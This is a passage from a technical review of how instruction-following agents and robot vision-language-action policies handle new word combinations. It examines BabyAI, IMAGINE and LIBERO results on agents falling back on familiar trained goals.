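In one version, feedback replaced the instruction during training, and a meaningless placeholder replaced the feedback at test time, so the agent never received a goal phrase. It still scored about 5 percentage points higher than the agent given an instruction, both on familiar missions and on average across the new ones. The instruction evidently did little for the agent that had it, and an agent can score points on these levels without knowing the goal.

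The average for new missions also covers unfamiliar starting positions, directions and room sizes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of "yellow box". McCallum and colleagues did not report which objects their agents approached in failed missions.

*FOSSIL* also drops the "done" action, and by default an agent can pick up a wrong object, put it down and carry on. In an extra test on familiar missions, the researchers ended the episode as a failure whenever the agent picked up a wrong object. The success rate of agents trained only on good demonstrations fell to 70 percent of its previous level, so about three in ten of their earlier successes must have included picking up a wrong object. Agents trained with feedback were hardly affected.

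This is direct evidence of trial and error. However, the researchers did not report which wrong objects the agents picked up, and did not run the stricter test on held-out combinations.

### Training on mistakes and comments

*FOSSIL* holds out the yellow ball, removing it from the training scenes both as a goal and as a background object. At test time, the agent therefore encounters both a new phrase and an object it has never seen. It also has to work from coloured images instead of BabyAI's usual list of numbers. The agent was trained on going to objects, picking them up and putting them next to each other, with about 12,000 demonstrations of each.

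Agents that imitated good demonstrations succeeded in 16.9 percent of the test missions with yellow balls. For a second group, the researchers left a third of the demonstrations unchanged and replaced many of the planner's actions in the rest with random ones, which the planner then had to correct for. This group scored 15.1 percent when nothing marked the mistakes. When a sentence, a numerical reward or both marked the useful and mistaken actions, the scores rose to between 68 and 72 percent.

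One plausible reason is that a good demonstration never shows what happens when the agent chooses the wrong object. A demonstration in which the agent picks up a green ball, with a comment that this was not the goal, gives the network a training signal for attending to the colour word.

The 70 percent is difficult to interpret as skill with new combinations, however, because the feedback continued during the test and came from a program that knew the right answer. When the researchers withheld feedback on familiar missions, the performance of agents trained on feedback sentences alone collapsed. Agents trained on both sentences and rewards, and also to predict the sentences, kept 70 to 80 percent of their performance.

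*FOSSIL* also lacks a clear comparison with familiar phrases. It repeats the scores for the groups trained on spoiled demonstrations, to the decimal, in a table labelled as results on familiar missions, so one of the labels may be wrong. Either way, we don't know how much the new combination lowers the scores, and if an agent also fails 85 percent of familiar missions, its problem is much more general than difficulty with "yellow ball". On familiar missions, the agents without feedback often completed some of the subgoals but rarely all of them.

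A further test removed the colour yellow from training completely. The agents with feedback still succeeded in 66.5 to 69.1 percent of missions with yellow goals, almost as often as with yellow balls. A pretrained encoder processed the instructions, but the network that processed the images was trained from scratch, so nothing had connected the word "yellow" to the colour. The agents must have relied on something else, perhaps the shape word, the strangeness of the object, or the running comments. Any of these could also account for some of the successes with yellow balls.

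### Matching each word to one property

Spilsbury and Ilin ran a better-controlled comparison. They held out six of the 18 pairs of colour and object, one for each colour: red ball, green box, blue key, purple ball, grey box and yellow key. They trained agents to imitate the bot, then tested them in the live environment on familiar and held-out pairs separately. They made the task easier than standard BabyAI by letting the agent see the whole grid.

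Spilsbury and Ilin tried two standard networks, a transformer and one in which the instruction rescales the visual features (FiLM). Such networks typically need about 2,500 demonstrations per goal to perform their best on familiar pairs. Both did worse on the held-out pairs, although the transformer did fairly well when it had a lot of data, much like the transformers on gSCAN. Their own agent reached a comparable level on familiar pairs with 50 demonstrations per goal, and did about as well on the held-out pairs.

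This agent has one module that marks the goal on the grid and another that plans a route to it. The first module gives each cell the score

S = ∏ σ(α Σ c·g + β),

where the sum runs over the words in the instruction and the product over the properties of the cell, such as colour and object type. The vectors c and g represent a property and a word, and their product c·g measures how well the two match. The function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and α and β are learned numbers.

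For the instruction "go to the red ball", a cell with a red ball has a colour factor near 1 because red matches "red", and a type factor near 1 because the object matches "ball". In a cell with a blue ball, the colour factor is near 0, so the product is too. The word "red" has the same effect whether "ball" or "box" follows it. During training, a penalty also pushes every match between a word and a property towards zero unless the task requires it. Without the penalty, some trained modules linked "box" to the colour blue.

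Spilsbury and Ilin compared this module with four alternatives. The table shows how well each one located the goal, measured by a soft F1 score. The score is 1 if the module puts all its weight on the right cell and 0 if it puts none there.

| Type of module | Familiar pairs | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 0.983 | 0.015 |
| Transformer | 1.000 | 0.799 |
| Penalty, but matches words to whole objects | 0.974 | 0.069 |
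| Matches words to properties, but no penalty | 0.891 | 0.739 |
| Matches words to properties, with penalty | 0.951 | 0.951 |

The FiLM module almost never found the goal for a held-out pair. Its score of 0.015 is too low for it to have used only the word "ball". In a scene with three balls, fully marking all of them would have put a third of its weight on the right cell and scored 0.5. The red ball instead got almost no weight, even though it matched both words. The gSCAN baseline similarly avoided red squares.

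The module may have marked a familiar object instead, such as a red box, which would suggest familiar-goal fallback, or it may have marked nothing. Both would get the same score. Marking nothing seems more likely for the module that matches words to whole objects, because the learned links between the blue key and the words "blue" and "key" were very weak. Training never required those links, and the penalty removed them.

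These scores measure the module, not the agent's behaviour. For complete agents, Spilsbury and Ilin reported success rates but not which objects the failing agents were in front of when they signalled "done". This would have been easy to record under the rule, because an agent that signals "done" in front of the wrong object shows which one it chose.

### Combining policies with "and", "or" and "not"

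*Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning*, by Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2025), builds the combination of words into the choice of actions, whereas Spilsbury and Ilin built it into the search for the goal. The world is a modified BabyAI with 18 kinds of object to pick up (three types in six colours). An episode ends when the agent picks up any object, so it can't try them in turn.

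Before the agent receives any instructions, it learns the value of each action for reaching each of the 18 kinds of object. The value is the total reward the agent can expect, including a large penalty for reaching the wrong object. From these values the researchers build nine value functions, one for each colour and one for each type. The function for "red", Q_red, is high for actions that lead to red objects and low for others.

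Simple arithmetic then produces policies for combinations without further practice. For "red key", the agent uses min(Q_red, Q_key), which is high only if both values are high. For "red or key", it uses the maximum. For "not red", it uses (Q_max + Q_min) − Q_red, where Q_max is the value when every object is a goal and Q_min is the value when none is.

A language model, either GPT-4 or the weaker GPT-3.5, translates the instruction into a formula. The model receives the nine value functions only as numbered symbols, so it must infer that, say, symbol 0 stands for "red". It generates ten formulas, the agent tries each one in 100 episodes, and any formula that succeeds in at least 92 percent of them becomes an example for later translations.

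Cohen and colleagues tested this on 162 instructions, such as "pick up a yellow object that is not a box". When trained on all of them, the GPT-4 version reached 92 percent, the same as an agent given the correct formulas. A standard BabyAI network reached about 80 percent after 21 million steps. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the agents on a random half of the instructions and tested them on the other half. The GPT-4 version did about equally well on both halves, but the standard network did much worse on the half it had not trained on.

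The 80 percent is not strong evidence of understanding, because an agent can often succeed by chance. The list includes the opposite of every instruction on it, so on average half of the 18 kinds of object satisfy an instruction. For "Pick up an object that is not yellow or not a box", 17 kinds do. Each scene has at least one correct object and four others chosen at random, so if all kinds are equally likely, an agent that picks up any object at random will succeed in about (1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 60 percent of episodes.

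The held-out test also concerns language more than action, because the agent had already practised reaching all 18 kinds of object, including red keys, even if "pick up a red key" was in the held-out half. On gSCAN, practice in going to red squares was enough to remove most of the baseline's difficulty with "red square".

This design lets anyone read the goal before the agent moves. If the language model drops "key" from "red key", the formula contains only the symbol for red, and the agent will pick up any red object. Someone reading the formula could see this partial compliance in advance. Cohen and colleagues discuss the GPT-3.5 version's errors qualitatively, but their main results are success rates, which do not show which wrong objects the agents picked up.

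A successful formula may not mean the same as the instruction. The formula for "not a box" would nearly always succeed on "not yellow or not a box", because almost every scene contains something other than a box. If the agent finds two formulas that work, it keeps the shorter one, so it could satisfy the instruction every time while pursuing a narrower goal.

### Learning "black" and "cube" before "black cube"

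The studies so far mostly change the network or the feedback. In *Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement*, Lin, Azaman and colleagues (2023) instead changed the order in which the agent learned its words. Their agent sees a three-dimensional room from its own viewpoint and has to reach one of four objects. The objects come in five colours and five shapes. The researchers trained the agent on 20 of the 25 colour-shape pairs and held out red capsule, green cube, blue cylinder, yellow prism and black sphere.

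The agent learned by reinforcement, earning 10 points for reaching the target and losing 3 for each collision with a wrong object, 1 for hitting a wall and 10 for running out of time. Lin and colleagues considered a task learned when the average score over 100 episodes reached 9. An agent that ignored the phrase and tried the four objects in random order would run into 1.5 wrong ones on average before the right one, so even without hitting a wall it would average only 10 − 1.5 × 3 = 5.5. An agent that averages 9 on held-out pairs must therefore be using the phrase.

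The table gives the thousands of training episodes before agents met this standard on each set of pairs.

| How the agent received the words | Trained pairs | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary code for each word | 67.4 | 94.8 |
| Text encoder trained from scratch | 116.2 | 185.9 |
| BERT, pretrained on text | 109.0 | Not reached by 200 |
| CLIP, pretrained on images with captions | 56.2 | 72.6 |
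| Arbitrary code, after 168 on single words | 0.6 | 5.5 |

With arbitrary codes, the agent met the standard on the trained pairs about 27,000 episodes before it met it on the held-out ones. The same network, tested on the same pairs, would have appeared to fail to generalize if training had stopped at 70,000 episodes, but to succeed if it had stopped at 100,000. The coding made the task easier because it gave colour and shape as separate inputs, so the agent did not have to split the phrase itself.

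For the last row, the agent first trained on one-word instructions such as "black", which meant reaching a black object of any shape. It then needed only 5,500 episodes of training on word pairs to meet the standard on held-out pairs, which Lin and colleagues describe as a twentyfold speed-up. But the single words had taken 168,000 episodes, so the total was considerably higher than when the agent trained only on pairs. Training on single words first saves effort only if the agent can reuse what it learned from them for many later tasks.

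CLIP helped, but BERT did not. Lin and colleagues found that CLIP's representations of the 25 phrases were arranged neatly by colour and shape, while BERT's overlapped. They suggest this is because CLIP learned words together with pictures.

Lin and colleagues also gave the agents three-word instructions, such as "red cube sphere", where the target was two shapes joined together. The agents that had learned single words and then pairs scored about 5.5 on average, on both familiar and new combinations. An agent that ignored the phrase and tried the objects in random order would also average 5.5, so it remains open how much these agents used the words, though the researchers treat the result as successful generalization. These agents clearly moved around the room more sensibly than the others.

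Agents that had trained only on pairs of words did worse the longer they trained. After 168,600 episodes, they averaged a reward of −23 on new combinations of three words. The penalty for running out of time is only 10 points, so they must have kept hitting wrong objects or walls. The reward does not show which, and Lin and colleagues did not report which objects the agents hit.

The agents trained on pairs also did badly on single-word instructions such as "black", averaging between 0 and 3 points after 67,400 episodes. This may be partly because they had never trained with one of the two inputs empty, but the result suggests that an agent can handle "black cube" well without having learned a meaning for "black" that works by itself.

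*Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2019), mentioned at the start, also attributes much of the difference to training conditions. Its agent, which likewise acted in a three-dimensional room, generalized better when it trained on more words and objects and when it saw the room from its own moving viewpoint.

### What failing agents did

The held-out results from BabyAI can't establish familiar-goal fallback, because they don't show where the failing agents went.

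van der Meer, Pirotta and Bruni (2020) looked more closely at failures in *Exploiting Language Instructions for Interpretable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*. Their BabyAI agents followed instructions such as "go to the green ball before go to the green box", some of which required repeated visits to an object. At test time, the researchers gave one of the objects an unknown colour, an unknown type, or both. This is a test of new words and not of new combinations, but the researchers counted two kinds of failure separately. An agent could break the instruction by visiting an object too early, or it could run out of time.

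The researchers compared an ordinary agent with one that had also learned to report its current target at every step. In the more complex levels, the reporting agent broke the instruction less often but ran out of time more often. The researchers found that it actively avoided the known object and in most cases never reached the unknown one.

An agent that had fallen back on a familiar goal would have gone to the known object. The reporting agent appears to have ruled out this object as its current target without being able to identify the right one. Some of the ordinary agent's more frequent early visits could be fallback, but they could also come from confusion about the order or number of visits.

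## An agent that invents its own goals: IMAGINE

In the studies covered so far, a researcher chose the new combinations and gave them to the agent after training. IMAGINE, which Colas and colleagues built in 2020, makes up new combinations during training and practises them. It is an autotelic agent, one that sets its own goals and trains itself to reach them. Some of the goals it makes up are impossible, but its attempts at them may still show how it interprets the phrases.

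### A world with a helpful partner

IMAGINE acts in Playground, a flat square world in which the agent is a hand that can move, grasp one object at a time and let go. Each scene holds three objects drawn from 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, water and food. Every object is red, green or blue. For each object, the agent receives a list of numbers that gives its type, colour, size and position, whether the hand is holding it, and how these have changed since the episode began. The numbers leave out the object's category, so the agent can learn only from language that lions and parrots are both animals.

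Each goal phrase uses one of three verbs. "Go bottom left" names an area to move to, and "grasp red cat" names an object to hold. To "grow" something, the agent has to bring it a supply. Animals grow with food or water, plants only with water, and furniture doesn't grow at all. The grammar allows about 250 achievable goals, including broad ones such as "grasp any animal" and "grow any red thing".

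A hand-written program, called the partner, plays the role of a parent. One of its two jobs is to arrange the scene so that the agent can achieve its goal. At the start of an episode, the agent tells the partner which goal it has chosen. For "grasp red cat", the partner adds a red cat and fills the other two places with random objects. For a goal that begins with "grow", it also adds a supply.

At the end of the episode, the partner describes what the agent achieved, for example "you grasp red door". The agent drops the "you" and adds "grasp red door" to its list of known goals. The partner never gives an instruction or a reward, and never says any of the phrases that Colas and colleagues held out for testing.

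Arranging the scene helps any policy, even one that ignores most of the phrase. If the test scenes follow the same rule, one of the three objects is always a red tree when the goal is "grasp red tree", so an agent that grabbed an object at random would succeed a third of the time. When the goal is "grow red tree", two of the three objects are the tree and the water. An agent that understood only "grow" and took the water to one of the other two objects at random would choose the tree half the time.

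### How a phrase becomes an action

A recurrent network, the language encoder, converts the goal phrase into 100 numbers. Both the policy and the learned reward function that scores its success take these numbers as input. The encoder is trained only with the reward function, and training the policy doesn't change it. If the encoder represents two phrases too similarly, both networks are affected, which limits how well one can be used to check the other.

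The reward function learns from the partner's descriptions. Each phrase the partner utters is a positive example for the final scene, and each known phrase it doesn't utter is a negative one. The reward function examines the objects one at a time:

R(s, g) = 1 if f(sᵢ ⊙ α(g)) > 0.5 for at least one object i, and 0 otherwise.

Here sᵢ holds the numbers for object i and for the agent's body, and α(g) is a list of weights between 0 and 1 computed from the phrase g. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each number by its weight. The network f is the same for every object, so whatever it learns about "red" from doors also applies to trees. The policy has a similar design, but it adds up its results for the three objects, and another network turns the sum into a movement.

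The learned weights are sometimes the opposite of what one would expect. For a phrase with "dog", they suppress the number that marks an object as a dog and keep the numbers for other types. The result is close to 0 for a dog and close to 1 for anything else, which identifies dogs just as well as the reverse would. For a phrase with "grow", the reward function gives most weight to the change in the object's size, while the policy also gives weight to the object's position.

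The agent also learns from episodes in which it missed its goal. It revisits stored experience, compares each moment with 40 candidate goals, and half the time replaces the original goal with one that the reward function scores as achieved. If the agent set out to grasp a cat and ended up holding a chair, the episode becomes practice at grasping chairs.

### Inventing "grow green tree"

IMAGINE invents goals by swapping words. It treats two words as interchangeable if they appear in two known phrases that are otherwise identical. Suppose the partner has said "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion". These phrases differ only in the verb, so the agent marks "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. If the partner has also said "grasp green tree", the agent can swap the verb to form "grow green tree", a phrase the partner has never said.

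The rule works on words alone, with no information about what can grow, so the same swap turns "grasp red lamp" into "grow red lamp". "Red" and "any" are interchangeable in many phrases, so the rule can also turn "grasp any blue thing" into the nonsensical "grasp red blue thing".

Starting from all the training phrases, the rule invents 136 new ones, which Colas and colleagues list in full:

| Invented phrases | Example | Number |
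|---|---|---|
| Achievable | "grow green tree" | 56 |
| Growing furniture | "grow red lamp" | 44 |
| Growing water, food or supplies | "grow blue water" | 12 |
| Unusual names for areas | "go right bottom" | 12 |
| Nonsense | "grasp red blue thing" | 12 |

Only 41 percent of the invented phrases are achievable by this count, though the paper's text gives 45 percent. Another 41 percent are impossible requests to grow something. Once goal invention is switched on, the agent draws half its goals from the invented list. If it draws evenly, it tries to grow furniture in about one episode in six.

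### Five kinds of test goal

Colas and colleagues held out 64 goals of five kinds. The table gives the policy's zero-shot performance, before the agent has invented any goals. The counts come from the paper's list of test goals, which differs from its text, where there are 4 flower goals and 48 plant goals.

| What is new | Example | Goals | Zero-shot success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colour with an object | "grasp red tree" | 4 | Excellent |
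| The word "flower" | "grasp red flower" | 8 | Fails |
| "Grasp" with the category "animal" | "grasp any animal" | 4 | Excellent |
| "Grasp" with the object "fly" | "grasp blue fly" | 4 | Excellent |
| "Grow" with plants | "grow green tree" | 44 | About half |

The first, third and fourth kinds are new combinations in the strict sense, and IMAGINE handles them well without having practised the phrases. However, the conditions were favourable because the agent could practise with red trees under other descriptions. When it happened to grasp a red tree in training, the partner could describe this as "grasp any tree", "grasp red plant" or "grasp any red thing". The gSCAN networks similarly practised walking to yellow squares that the commands never called yellow.

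The goal "Grasp any animal" is hard because nothing in the scene marks an object as an animal. The agent has to learn which objects are animals from phrases about growing animals, then use that knowledge when grasping.

The flower goals contain a word that was missing from training, so they don't test whether the agent can combine words it knows. Given a goal such as "grasp red flower", an agent that followed only "red" would still often pick the right object out of three. Colas and colleagues suggest that the unknown word disturbs the agent's behaviour, but they don't report what the agent did.

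### Learning that plants need water

Zero-shot, the agent took food to plants about as often as it took them water. It would do the same for an animal, for which either would work.

Unusually, the researchers recorded what the agent did in response to a new phrase, not just whether it succeeded. Its difficulty came from not knowing that trees don't grow when given food, a fact it couldn't get from the words "grow green tree". Colas and colleagues call its behaviour a sensible generalization, and point out that no zero-shot policy could do better than 50 percent without knowing this fact.

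The behaviour partly resembles familiar-goal fallback, because the agent applied a routine it had learned for animals. But it brought the supply to the plant, so it had not replaced "grow green tree" with a trained goal such as "grow green lion". It followed both the verb and the noun but used the wrong method.

It is unclear which objects the test scenes contained. The paper describes the partner as adding only water when the goal is to grow a plant, so the agent would rarely have any food to bring by mistake. The test presumably used scenes that contained both food and water.

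Once the agent starts inventing goals, it corrects the mistake. It chooses "grow green tree" as its goal, and the partner puts a green tree in the scene. The reward function returns 1 if the policy brings the tree water, which makes it grow, and 0 if the policy brings food, which has no effect. Reinforcement learning then shifts the policy towards water, although nobody has told the agent whether it was right or wrong. Colas and colleagues call this behavioural adaptation.

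The correction is possible because the two networks learned different things about "grow" from animals. The policy learned to bring food or water, while the reward function learned to check the result, a change in size. The same check works for plants. If the reward function had learned to check whether a supply was next to the object, it would have rewarded food as well, and the mistake would have persisted.

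The reward function may also have had indirect evidence that plants can grow. The partner never said "grow green tree", but "grow any green thing" was among the training goals. A partner that gave every valid description would have used this phrase if the agent watered a green tree by chance.

In another experiment, Colas and colleagues filtered out half of the goals that the agent would otherwise have invented. The agent's success on phrases about growing plants that it had invented was not significantly different from its success on similar phrases that it had not. It did better on both than agents that never invented goals. Practice with some plants therefore carried over to phrases the agent had never practised. A lookup policy that stored a separate behaviour for each phrase would not show this, although one that matched a new plant phrase to a practised one might.

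### What goal invention adds to the score

The table gives average success rates over ten training runs. The modular policy described above processes each object with the same network, while the flat policy takes in the whole scene at once. Both policies use the modular reward function.

| Policy | Trained goals | Test goals, with invention | Test goals, without invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
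| Flat | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Most of the rise from 0.51 to 0.76 probably comes from learning to water plants, rather than from a general gain in handling new phrases. The average covers 64 goals, of which 44 are about growing plants. An agent that succeeded on all 12 new combinations with "grasp" or colours, half of the plant goals and none of the flower goals would score (12 + 22) / 64 = 0.53, close to the 0.51 scored without goal invention. The rise of 0.25 is equivalent to 16 more goals. The 12 combinations had little room to improve and the agent can't invent phrases with "flower", so nearly all of the gain must come from plants.

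IMAGINE's best evidence on new combinations of familiar words is how well the agent did before it invented any goals. Inventing goals mainly helped it learn a fact about the world that the words didn't convey.

The flat policy is a weak test of the same question. It scored only 0.15 or 0.17 on new phrases, but it also scored only 0.40 on phrases it had trained on, so much of its difficulty had nothing to do with new combinations. Goal invention made no significant difference to its performance, even though it received the same kind of reward for invented goals as the modular policy.

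In a separate comparison, Colas and colleagues trained reward functions on 50,000 recorded episodes and measured their F1 score, which is 1 when a reward function identifies every achieved goal with no false positives. The modular version scored 0.98 on training goals and 0.64 (standard deviation 0.22) on test goals. The flat version scored 0.60 on training goals and 0.22 on test goals, too low to train a policy.

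A score of 0.64 means the reward function makes a fair number of mistakes on new phrases. Some mistakes are expected with flowers, since the reward function generalized well on the other four kinds of goal. But whenever it misjudges an invented phrase, the agent practises the wrong thing and counts it as success.

The quality of the invented phrases also matters. When Colas and colleagues mixed in more random strings of words, the improvement on test goals was no longer significant. Replacing all the invented phrases with random strings produced no significant gain either, so the benefit didn't come simply from adding noise to training.

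### Trying to grow a lamp

No action can achieve "grow red lamp", but the agents do bring supplies to furniture. Colas and colleagues compare this to a child trying to feed a doll.

On their reading, the agent is extending "grow" sensibly. It has learned that things get bigger when it brings them food or water, and it hasn't been told that furniture is different. The generalization holds for trees but not for lamps, and the agent can't distinguish the two cases before it tries them. If this is correct, both "grow" and "lamp" contribute their usual meanings, and the agent fails only because lamps don't grow when given food or water.

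The behaviour could also come from habit. The agent has often taken supplies to animals after phrases with "grow", and it may do the same with whatever object is nearby, without any connection to the lamp getting bigger. A map of the phrase representations from one training run gives this some support, because the phrases were grouped mainly by verb and then by colour, with little visible effect from the type of object. The policy may therefore represent "grow red lamp" much like "grow red lion".

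Strict familiar-goal fallback would look different, though. The trained phrases closest to "grow red lamp" include "grasp red lamp" and "grow red lion". An agent that fell back on the first would pick up the lamp, and one that fell back on the second would take the supply to a lion if there was one. Taking a supply to a lamp achieves neither of these trained goals, but is what we would expect from an agent that combined the verb with the noun.

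However, the evidence doesn't connect the behaviour to the phrase. Colas and colleagues counted how often, in the last 600 episodes, the agent brought food or water to furniture or another supply, regardless of its goal at the time. An agent whose goal was "grow any red thing", a phrase from its training, could have added to the count by taking water to a red lamp.

The count rose only in agents that invented goals outside the test set, such as growing furniture, and not in agents restricted to inventing achievable goals. The furniture phrases therefore seem to have caused the behaviour, but they could have done so by changing which objects were in the scene. When the agent chooses "grow red lamp", the partner makes sure that the scene's three objects include a red lamp and a supply. Even a policy that ignored "red lamp" would then take supplies to lamps more often.

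The third object could show whether the agent followed the whole phrase or fell back on growing something familiar. If that object is drawn evenly from the 32 types, it is an animal or a plant about 60 percent of the time. An agent that fell back would often take the supply to that animal or plant, whereas one that followed the phrase would take it to the lamp. Colas and colleagues don't report this comparison.

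How the reward function scores these attempts also matters. If it correctly checks the lamp's size, the agent never rewards itself for "grow red lamp", and any persistence must come from what it has learned about other goals. If it wrongly accepts a lamp with water beside it, the agent has in effect trained itself to put water beside lamps. The published F1 scores cover only achievable goals, so they don't distinguish these cases. Someone who heard "grow red lamp" might correctly predict where the agent would take the supply but be wrong about what it was trying to achieve.

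In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021), two of whom worked on IMAGINE, note that the agent pursued only its own goals in the original experiments and that its potential to take instructions from a partner had not been demonstrated. The IMAGINE researchers did give it held-out phrases in the tests, which is technically much the same as giving it instructions, but nobody had examined how the agent would weigh a person's request against a goal of its own.

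### Later agents that use language models

IMAGINE can only form new goals by recombining its partner's words. Later agents can use language models to generate almost any goal, which makes it harder to check whether behaviour matches the goal. A few lines of code can test whether a tree has grown, but not whether an agent has achieved the goal "waste food".

That goal comes from LMA3, an agent that acts in a simulated kitchen described entirely in text. In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT describes what the agent achieved in each episode, proposes new goals, and judges whether the agent reached them. The agent collected about 9,000 different goal descriptions in 10,000 episodes.

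LMA3 is nearly a lookup policy by design. For each goal phrase, it stores the shortest sequence of actions that has achieved it. The kitchen starts the same in every episode, so the agent can replay the sequence. When the language model proposes a more complex goal, such as serving a fried potato and a roasted apple on a dining chair, it also breaks that goal into two to four goals the agent already knows. The agent then plays the stored sequences one after another, sometimes cutting the last one short and acting at random to explore.

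The agent's controller therefore never has to interpret a new combination of words. The language model does this when it chooses the parts, and if it chooses badly, the plan may not match the phrase. The parts can also interfere with each other, because the agent recorded each sequence from the start of an episode, not from the kitchen's state after the previous part.

Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues checked the language model's judgements of success against human labels for 100 episodes. The model rejected 9 percent of the true successes and accepted 9 percent of the true failures. IMAGINE's reward function never had this kind of check, in which people directly compare a goal phrase with what the agent did. The sample was small, and the check measured whether the agent succeeded, not which other goal it had achieved when it failed.

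The researchers also tested LMA3 on 69 goals with hand-written success checks, such as "slice the red apple". After they used these checks to search the agent's stored sequences, the agent could achieve 98 percent of the goals. Its score was lower before the search because it had sometimes done the right thing but stored it under another description. A mismatch between phrase and behaviour can therefore come from the labelling as well as from the policy.

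*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) went further and let language models invent both the task and the world it takes place in. One model describes a task in words, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. Another writes the program that simulates the bridge, rewards progress and checks whether the agent has succeeded. A simulated robot then learns the task by reinforcement learning.

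Each task has its own specialist policy, which starts from a policy for a similar task. The policy receives images and information about the robot's joints, but not the task description, so it is not language-conditioned. The new phrase affects the robot's behaviour only through the code. If the code rewards reaching the far side of the bridge by any route, the robot may learn to go round the moving segments, even though the described task is to cross them.

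Faldor and colleagues tested how well the code captured the task descriptions by asking 50 people to judge whether the robots had completed their tasks. These judgments matched the program's results 72.7 percent of the time. The researchers had also considered using vision models to assess completion, but found them not yet accurate enough.

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) uses Little-Zoo, a text-only world based on Playground. The agent is a small language model trained by reinforcement learning. It chooses its goals from a pool the researchers provide instead of inventing them. About 80 percent of these goals are impossible because the scene lacks something the agent needs. For example, it can't grow a lion without water, because it needs water to obtain plants.

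MAGELLAN adds a second model that predicts how likely the agent is to succeed at each goal. The agent practises the goals whose predicted success has changed most, measured by |Cₜ(g) − Cₜ₋ₙ(g)|, where Cₜ(g) is the current prediction for goal g and Cₜ₋ₙ(g) is the prediction from n updates earlier. Under this rule, the agent would soon stop practising a goal like "grow red lamp", because the chance of success would stay at zero. IMAGINE has no such filter and keeps sampling impossible goals.

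The predictions also worked fairly well for goals outside the training pool. They differed from the actual success rate by 0.01 on average for grasping and 0.05 for growing plants, but by 0.30 for growing carnivores, the hardest goals. A goal in Little-Zoo consists of an instruction and a starting scene, so an unseen goal may pair a familiar instruction with a new scene, and these results don't isolate the effect of new word combinations.

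Little-Zoo checks whether the agent has reached each goal, so the success rates don't depend on scoring by a language model. The main results don't show what the agent does when it fails, or how it behaves in the many scenes where the instruction is impossible. Someone could correctly predict that the agent won't grow the lion and still not know whether it will try, or whether it will grow something else.

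## Robot policies built on pretrained vision-language models

The gSCAN networks and IMAGINE had to learn from scratch what words like "red" and "tree" refer to, but a robot policy can start with that knowledge if it is built on a pretrained vision-language model. Such a model learns from large collections of images and text, and can describe a picture of a kitchen before it is trained on any robot data. Researchers turn it into a vision-language-action model (VLA) by training it further on recordings of robots, so that it takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements.

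Pretraining ought to help with new combinations of goal words. A network that already connects "plate" with plates and "cabinet" with cabinets shouldn't need a demonstration of every phrase that contains those words. Fang, Feng and colleagues explain in *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) that users typically fine-tune a vision-language-action model (VLA), meaning they train it further on demonstrations of a few tasks in their own setting, and hope it will handle other tasks too.

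### Scenes that give the instruction away

Narrow fine-tuning could undo the benefit of pretraining by erasing what the network knew about words, or by letting it succeed without using them. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of both. A fine-tuned model's answer to a maths problem degenerated into repetitive gibberish, although the original model could solve it. This shows a loss of conversational ability, but doesn't show that the network had forgotten what a plate looks like.

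The evidence that policies can do without the words is stronger. Operators often collect demonstrations by repeating one task many times in one scene. If a cabinet in the picture nearly always comes with "open the cabinet", the picture gives the instruction away. Lian and colleagues express this as

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The left side is how much information the instruction ℓ and the action a share once the image v is known. The right side is how uncertain the instruction is given the image. If the image determines the instruction, the right side is 0, so the left side must also be 0, and the network can predict the action just as well without the words.

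In three of the four suites of LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks, a policy can identify the task from the scene without the instruction. Each suite contains ten tasks. In Spatial, the arm always moves a black bowl, but the bowl starts in different places. In Object, the arm picks up different objects, and in Long it carries out tasks with several steps. All ten tasks in Goal share one scene, so the policy needs the instruction to determine, for example, whether to put a bowl in the drawer or on the stove.

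Fang and colleagues took three VLAs that other teams had fine-tuned on LIBERO and removed the instruction at test time. Lian and colleagues trained a model without any instructions. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Policy | Instruction at test time | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Yes | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | No | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
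| π0 | Yes | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 |
| π0 | No | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 |
| π0.5 | Yes | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 |
| π0.5 | No | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |
| Model trained without instructions | No | 90.2 | 99.6 | 9.8 | 86.0 |

Without any instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 69.1 percent of the time on average, so a high score on three of the suites is weak evidence that a policy understands its instructions. The policy may still use an instruction when it gets one. π0's steep drop doesn't show that it understands words well, because an empty instruction is an unfamiliar input that could itself disrupt π0's behaviour.

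### Asking for something else in a familiar scene

A more telling test is to give the policy an instruction that conflicts with what it usually does in the scene. Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF to do this. It keeps LIBERO's scene layouts but uses counterfactual instructions, which are feasible but differ from the task trained in that scene. Of its 50 tasks, 15 target objects that were only background during training, 10 require picking up a different object, 10 have several steps, and 15 involve objects absent from fine-tuning. Each policy attempted every task 50 times.

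The researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the object named in the instruction, which they call faithful grounding, and whether it touched the object from the trained task, which they call biased grounding. They also recorded which of the two tasks the arm completed. The table gives percentages averaged over the four groups.

| Policy | Touched the named object | Touched the trained task's object | Completed the request | Completed the trained task |
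|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 56.1 | 13.8 | 39.3 |

When instructed to do something else, OpenVLA-OFT still completed the trained task in 78.6 percent of trials, a direct measurement of familiar-goal fallback. Its 0.4 percent success rate alone would have made it look incompetent.

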